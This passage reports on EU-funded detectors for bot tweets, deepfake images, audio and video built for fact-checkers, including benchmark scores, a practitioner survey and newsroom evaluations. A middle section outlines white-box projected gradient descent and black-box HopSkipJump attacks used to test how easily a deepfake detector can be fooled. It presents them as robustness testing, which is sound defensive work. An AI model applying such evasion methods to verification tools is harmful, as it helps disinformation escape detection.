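CEA built a detector to identify automated accounts from the wording of a single tweet. Most other methods need a history of posts or profile data, which a new account does not have. CEA wanted to catch new automated accounts before they could spread disinformation widely.

The detector uses RoBERTa, a language model trained on large amounts of text, with a small classifier on top. On TweepFake, a public collection of 25,572 tweets, half written by humans and half by bots, it classified 91.3% of the tweets correctly. But tweets from the same accounts appeared in both the training and the test data, so the detector could have learned to recognise the accounts. CEA redivided the collection ten times, keeping each human and the bots that imitated them together in either the training or the test data. Accuracy then ranged from 61.5% to 93.9%, with an average of about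 79%. In the worst case, the detector caught only 39% of the bot tweets.

CEA also collected 725,227 tweets from 47 politicians and other public figures, and trained a separate copy of the language model GPT-2 to imitate each of them. Detectors trained and tested on this material were right 91% to 95% of the time, even on unfamiliar accounts. Foteinopoulou and colleagues concluded that these imitations were easier to detect than the GPT-2 tweets in TweepFake, and expected text from newer models to be harder to detect. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these scores don't measure how well the detectors would handle text from the language models of 2026.

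### Media collected online

For images and audio, there is more direct evidence of how well laboratory scores predict performance on material circulating online. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected material that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024, on social media or through the verification site TrueMedia.org. It has 1,975 images, 56.5 hours of audio and 45 hours of video, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They tested UFD, AASIST and RawNet2, but not RINE, SPAI or CERTH's speech detectors.

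| Detector | Type | AUC, original test data | AUC, Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Outside the laboratory, the detectors kept almost none of their earlier performance. UFD classified practically every image as fake. The audio detectors' near-perfect scores came from ASVspoof 2019, the same collection that CERTH used, so CERTH's 7.75% is very weak evidence about performance on speech found online. RINE did better than UFD in the laboratory and might do better outside it too, but its results on DALL-E 3 give little reason for confidence.

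The collection is harder to classify than a random sample of online media, because people tended to submit items they could not judge themselves. The test is still relevant, because journalists would use a detector on much the same kind of material. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites similar findings elsewhere, including one in which the performance of leading detectors fell towards chance on images chosen because they deceive people.

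Commercial detectors did considerably better. The best image detector was right 82% of the time, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The best audio detector reached 89% accuracy. That figure may be too high, because when the labellers could not tell whether a recording was fake, they relied partly on results from commercial detectors. Fraunhofer was among the seven suppliers, but Chandra and colleagues anonymised the scores.

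Retraining on part of the new collection helped the open audio detectors most, raising their accuracy on the rest of it to between 82% and 86%. The retrained image detectors reached only 61% to 69%, perhaps because they had so few images to learn from. Audio detection was still about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which people often add to deepfakes. Chandra and colleagues estimated the accuracy of human analysts at 90% or more, based on how often their labellers agreed. Unlike the detectors, which had only the file, those analysts could also search for the original source.

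MeVer has since tried to make retraining routine. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) describes RINE and SPAI as still vulnerable to new generators. The paper's system uses a language model to find fact-checking articles about AI-generated images, and a second model to pick out the images that match the text. It collected 2,884 images from 3,841 articles. About 92% of the labels were right in a manual check of 300 images.

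The group added 5,439 images from 19 recent generators and mixed in older training data so that the detectors would still recognise images from earlier generators. Average accuracy rose by 8% for RINE and 9.14% for SPAI. The group split each generator's images between training and testing, so tests on those images measure how well a detector recognises output from generators included in its training. The newest of the 19 date from December 2025, so generators released in 2026 would again be new to the detectors.

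## What fact-checkers asked for and how the tools were tried

While the research institutes were developing their detectors, DW and ATC asked practitioners what help they needed. The two partners then built AI services into a test version of Truly Media, but these services only partly met those needs.

### The 2022 survey

DW Innovation and ATC iLab surveyed 19 European practitioners. About four in five worked for fact-checking or news organisations, and the rest were disinformation experts who knew the work well. Most of the 19 (68%) belonged to a specialised verification team.

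Of the 19 respondents, 84% had a high or moderate need for help detecting fully synthetic items, and 89% had the same need for synthetic elements in otherwise ordinary media. The share was also 89% for disinformation narratives, where respondents most wanted to identify the actors and networks behind a story. They asked for quick results, fewer false alarms from deepfake detectors, and a way to match new items with ones that other fact-checkers had already debunked.

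Explainability and transparency were each important or very important to 84% of respondents. No respondent had come across a verification tool with features dedicated to making its AI trustworthy or transparent. One warned that nobody would trust a black-box detector. Another said that some users accept a result only as an alert to investigate further manually.

Several respondents were less hopeful about AI. One fact-checker wrote, "We hardly find deepfakes, but we do see many 'cheap fakes'", meaning simple edits that people can expose without AI. Another called deepfake detectors "rarely helpful" because of their low hit rate, lack of transparency and cost, and expected logic and intuition to work better for the foreseeable future. A third fact-checker knew of a system that searched social media for possible disinformation, and considered 85% of its suggestions unsuitable for fact-checking.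 These complaints don't contradict the high percentages, since people can badly need help and still get little from existing tools. Only 16% thought AI was overrated for this kind of work.

The survey had 19 respondents, so each person accounts for about five percentage points, and the 84% who needed help with synthetic items were 16 people. Even in a random sample, that result would have a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 97%. DW and ATC instead chose people whose work reflected how specialised verification was at the time, and those who agree to answer questions about AI support may be keener on it than their colleagues. The survey is good evidence that these needs existed among specialists, but it cannot show how common they were among European journalists. It also cannot settle close rankings, since the ratings for spoken word (58%) and other audio (53%), for example, differ by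 one person.

### The lab version of Truly Media

The lab version had eight services by February 2024, according to AI4Media's *Eight new AI services to support future media verification work* (2024). The table compares them with the survey.

| Medium | Respondents who rated AI support important or very important | Services in the lab version |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 84% | None |
| Video | 68% | Deepfake detection; video summaries |
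| Text | 68% | Detection of tweets written by GPT-2 |
| Spoken word / other audio | 58% / 53% | Five audio services |

Fraunhofer IDMT contributed four of the audio services. One recognised speech made with the program Descript, and the others looked for passages copied within a recording, segments shared by several recordings, and changes of microphone. CERTH supplied a second detector of synthetic speech, meant to cover more programs, and both video services. CEA supplied the text detector. Audio had the most services, probably because one of the partners specialised in it, although respondents had given it some of the lowest ratings.

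Photos had the highest rating but no dedicated detector. CERTH's deepfake service could score faces in still images, but it did not cover fully synthetic portraits, which respondents wanted to detect in profile pictures. DW Innovation had listed synthetic image detection among the planned functions in 2020, and CERTH was developing such detectors within AI4Media, so the gap was more in integration than in research. The text detector covered a model from 2019, although ChatGPT had by then been public for over a year.

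The lab version also had no tool for mapping narratives, although in September 2023 AI4Media still described this as one of the use case's two main topics.

Later accounts, including DW Innovation's *AI in Media Tools* and Futurium's *AI4Media Use Cases demo videos on AI application in Media now live!*, count nine services, but neither identifies the ninth in its text. CNR supplied none of the first eight, but DW's closing account lists it among the partners that worked on the components, so the ninth may be CNR's, though this is only a guess.

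### How Deutsche Welle tested the services

DW and ATC tested whether the services fitted Truly Media and existing verification work. They also checked the services against business requirements and the rules a media organisation might set for AI. The agenda of AI4Media's *7th plenary meeting* (2023) gave each use case ten minutes for "first evaluation outcomes", so some results existed by early 2023.

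AI4Media does not seem to have published those results. The use-case category in AI4Media's *Public Reports* is empty. CORDIS's *A European Excellence Centre for Media, Society and Democracy* confirms that the partners developed and evaluated 11 demonstrators across the seven use cases, but it gives no findings. Basic information is missing, including how many people tried the Truly Media services, what material they checked, and how often they were right with and without the tools.

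Accounts also differ on how realistic the tests were. The European Commission wrote in 2026 that DW and VRT had tested AI4Media's tools in "real-world settings". But in mid-2024, shortly before the project ended, DW Innovation's *GAI and LLMs in Content Verification* (2024) reported that only test users, not newsroom investigators, had operated the demonstrator. In its closing account, DW Innovation mentioned tests with many media professionals at DW and called the lab version "still unreleased". Most likely, DW's staff tried the services but did not rely on them for daily verification.

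### Explaining the deepfake service

DW published much more about its attempt to make one service understandable. It chose CERTH's deepfake detector and concentrated on transparency and robustness.

CERTH wrote a technical model card. DW and CERTH then rewrote it for managers and curious users, adding explanations and a new section on privacy, fairness, legal compliance and other risks. A business manager at ATC used this material to prepare a short guide for journalists. It explains how to interpret a score, why false results occur and how to get the best analysis. Users could open it from a "Transparent AI" menu in Truly Media or from a link beside their results.

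Robustness here means how well a detector withstands deliberate attempts to fool it. IBM Research in Dublin helped CERTH to test this with IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Gray (2023), in *Exploring Transparent Robustness for AI Powered Media Tools*, describes two simulated attacks. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has full access to the network and can calculate which changes to an image will raise its error most. The method that CERTH and IBM used, projected gradient descent, repeats a small step:

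$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\left(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps and $L$ is the network's penalty for a wrong answer. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which way to change each pixel to increase the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The operation $\Pi$ trims the total change to a fixed limit, so that people will not notice it.

In a "black-box" attack, the attacker can only submit material and see the detector's results. The partners used HopSkipJump, which typically starts from an image the detector already misclassifies and gradually changes it to resemble the intended fake, checking that the detector still misclassifies it. Gray points out that restricting access to the network helps against white-box attacks but does not stop black-box attacks.

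CERTH and IBM also tried defences such as JPEG compression and smoothing, which can remove an attacker's tiny changes. These defences can also affect accuracy on ordinary videos, probably because they remove some of the traces that the detector needs. Gray gives no results for the attacks or the defences. DW reported that CERTH had "enhanced" the detector's robustness, but gave no before-and-after figures. According to Gray, the partners described the simulated attacks and their effects in the service's model card.

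DW and IBM wrote a separate guide for managers on robustness. Gray concluded that such descriptions increase trust, but did not report measuring trust. More trust would not always be desirable, because a good guide should make a journalist more sceptical of a high score for a blurred face in a crowd.

The documents explained how the detector worked in general, but users often want to know why it reached a particular result. *vera.ai results integrated in Truly Media* (Tsabouraki, 2025) reported that in later user tests, a percentage or an "AI-generated" tag was not enough, and users wanted reasons, such as repetitive phrasing in a specific sentence. A model card cannot provide those reasons, and it may not be possible to explain a neural network's output in such terms.

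### The successor tools in vera.ai

The EU project vera.ai began in September 2022 and ran for three years, almost two of which overlapped with AI4Media. By June 2025, Truly Media had five vera.ai services: detectors for synthetic images, video, audio and text, and a tool that extracts key frames from videos. The image detector was also in the Verification plugin, according to EBU's *And that's a wrap!* (2025).

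*Evaluation report* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025) describes six rounds of testing between October 2023 and July 2025. AFP led the tests in the plugin, and DW and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran sessions in which 52 people gave detailed feedback. This evaluation is far better documented than AI4Media's, but many of the tools were new or retrained, so its figures do not apply to the 2024 lab version.

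For photos, vera.ai supplied what was missing. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, tested the image detectors on 2,691 pictures, half of them fake, including those from Deepfake-Eval-2024. The table shows the results at a cut-off of 0.70.

| Detector | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LDM, the main detector open to plugin users | 20% | 2% |
| RINE, adapted to online images | 53% | 3% |
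| SPAI, adapted to online images | 55% | 6% |
| Best detector from the University of Naples | 65% | 5% |

RINE and SPAI both had an AUC of 0.89, well above the 0.56 that the older UFD reached on Deepfake-Eval-2024, although Viginum's collection also included other images. Teyssou and colleagues do not describe the training data of the adapted versions, so it may overlap with the test images. RINE was right about 95% of the images it flagged, but only because half the pictures in the test were fake. In a batch of 1,000 images with 100 fakes, at the same rates, it would catch 53 fakes, miss 47, and wrongly flag 27 real images.

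The vera.ai team withheld several newer detectors from most users while it investigated their false alarms. This meant missing many fakes but wrongly flagging fewer photos, a reasonable choice for newsrooms that fear publishing a false accusation.

AFP's evaluators had noticed a rise in cloned voices by late 2024, so AI4Media's emphasis on audio had become more useful than the survey suggested. But the second version of Fraunhofer IDMT's audio detector caught only four of 17 synthetic recordings, most of them only partly, and wrongly flagged four of ten real ones. The samples were very small, but Teyssou and colleagues were right to conclude that the tool was not ready for release. Fraunhofer IDMT traced some of the problems to training material and fixed them.

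The two groups of evaluators disagreed about how to present such uncertain results. In the sessions run by DW and EBU, participants liked seeing information about uncertainty and separate scores for short segments. They preferred to avoid green, which might suggest that a recording was safe to use. AFP's team recommended one overall score and traffic-light colours. It also advised Fraunhofer IDMT not to display a theoretical false-positive rate because this made users reluctant to rely on the tool, although AFP's own results justified that reluctance.

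The deepfake video detector, which CERTH had retrained, recognised new face swaps in cryptocurrency scams and fake advertisements. It still raised false alarms over blurred background faces, for example at a Kremlin ceremony and a Trump rally. These errors confirm that the detector is weak on crowds, as its scoring method made likely. The evaluators reported individual cases, not error rates.

A new text detector from KInIT, a Slovak research institute, replaced CEA's tweet detector in Truly Media. In another session, ten participants examined an article that the evaluators had generated with ChatGPT about an invented Spanish ban on almond milk. They were suspicious but undecided, and the plugin's text tool correctly identified the article as machine-written. The participants did not consider the use of AI a key sign of deception, because people also use it to save time when writing.

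Work on narratives only partly filled that gap. One tool searches for accounts that coordinate to share the same material, and testers found it powerful for long investigations but less suited to breaking news. Another tool, which traces topics over time, failed on a set of about 6,000 posts, and testers struggled to think of concrete uses for it. An alert system monitored known problematic accounts on Facebook, but only three of the 134 alerts that evaluators reviewed contained something they could fact-check.

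The alert system stopped in August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, which supplied its data. X had already restricted access in 2023, and the plugin's tool for analysing Twitter networks could no longer collect new posts. The same restrictions may be part of the reason AI4Media's lab version never had a narrative tool.

AI-CODE, an EU project still running in 2026, also builds on AI4Media's work. According to DW Innovation, DW's part covers more sophisticated synthetic media and disinformation on decentralised or immersive platforms.

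### How fact-checkers use detectors

Teyssou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that media guidelines generally advise journalists not to use a detector as their only proof. Fact-checkers use its result to corroborate inconsistencies they have found by other means. Papadopoulos described the technology to the European Commission as a "first line of defence" that does not replace human judgement. AFP's team also advises fact-checkers to look for the earliest copy of an image, because repeated sharing and compression make detection harder.

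During the 2024 US election campaign, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to enlarge the crowd in a photo of a Detroit rally. An American academic project wrongly flagged the photo as AI-generated and withdrew the verdict 24 hours later. An experimental version of RINE made the same mistake in AFP's tests. The version open to fact-checkers did not, and the Observers, a fact-checking team at France 24, cited its result as a clue that the photo was probably real.

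The plugin's developers designed it to help expose fakes, not to confirm that something is authentic. According to Viginum's later figures for LDM, the detector left 98% of real images unflagged, but also 80% of fakes. A real image is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely as a fake to go unflagged, so the absence of a flag is almost no evidence of authenticity.

False alarms can do more direct harm. In July 2025, two videos of a Palestinian journalist covered in blood after an attack in Gaza went viral as people accused her of staging them. The deepfake detector flagged both, although nobody suspected a face swap. AFP's evaluators strongly advised the fact-checking editor not to use the results as proof.

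In mid-2025, AFP surveyed 72 users of the plugin, including journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. They rated their trust in its results at 3.83 out of 5, though as existing users they were probably more favourable than people who had stopped using it. The image detector scored 3.44 and the deepfake video detector 3.22, well below the 4.44 for the tool that extracts key frames. DW Innovation's *Completing vera.ai* (2026) reported more than 160,000 weekly users of the plugin in early 2026, but that figure covers all its functions. Most of the advanced tools require registration, and only 1,388 people had access to them when AFP's team wrote its evaluation in 2025.

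Of the 72 respondents, 47 named key frames as the most useful feature for their daily work. Fact-checkers use the frames to search for earlier copies of a video. This helps because most falsified videos on social media are real recordings in a misleading context, which fits the complaint from 2022 that cheap fakes were a bigger problem than deepfakes. Fully AI-generated videos became more common in vera.ai's last months, and fact-checkers then used the same tool to look for distorted faces and check individual frames for Google's SynthID watermark.
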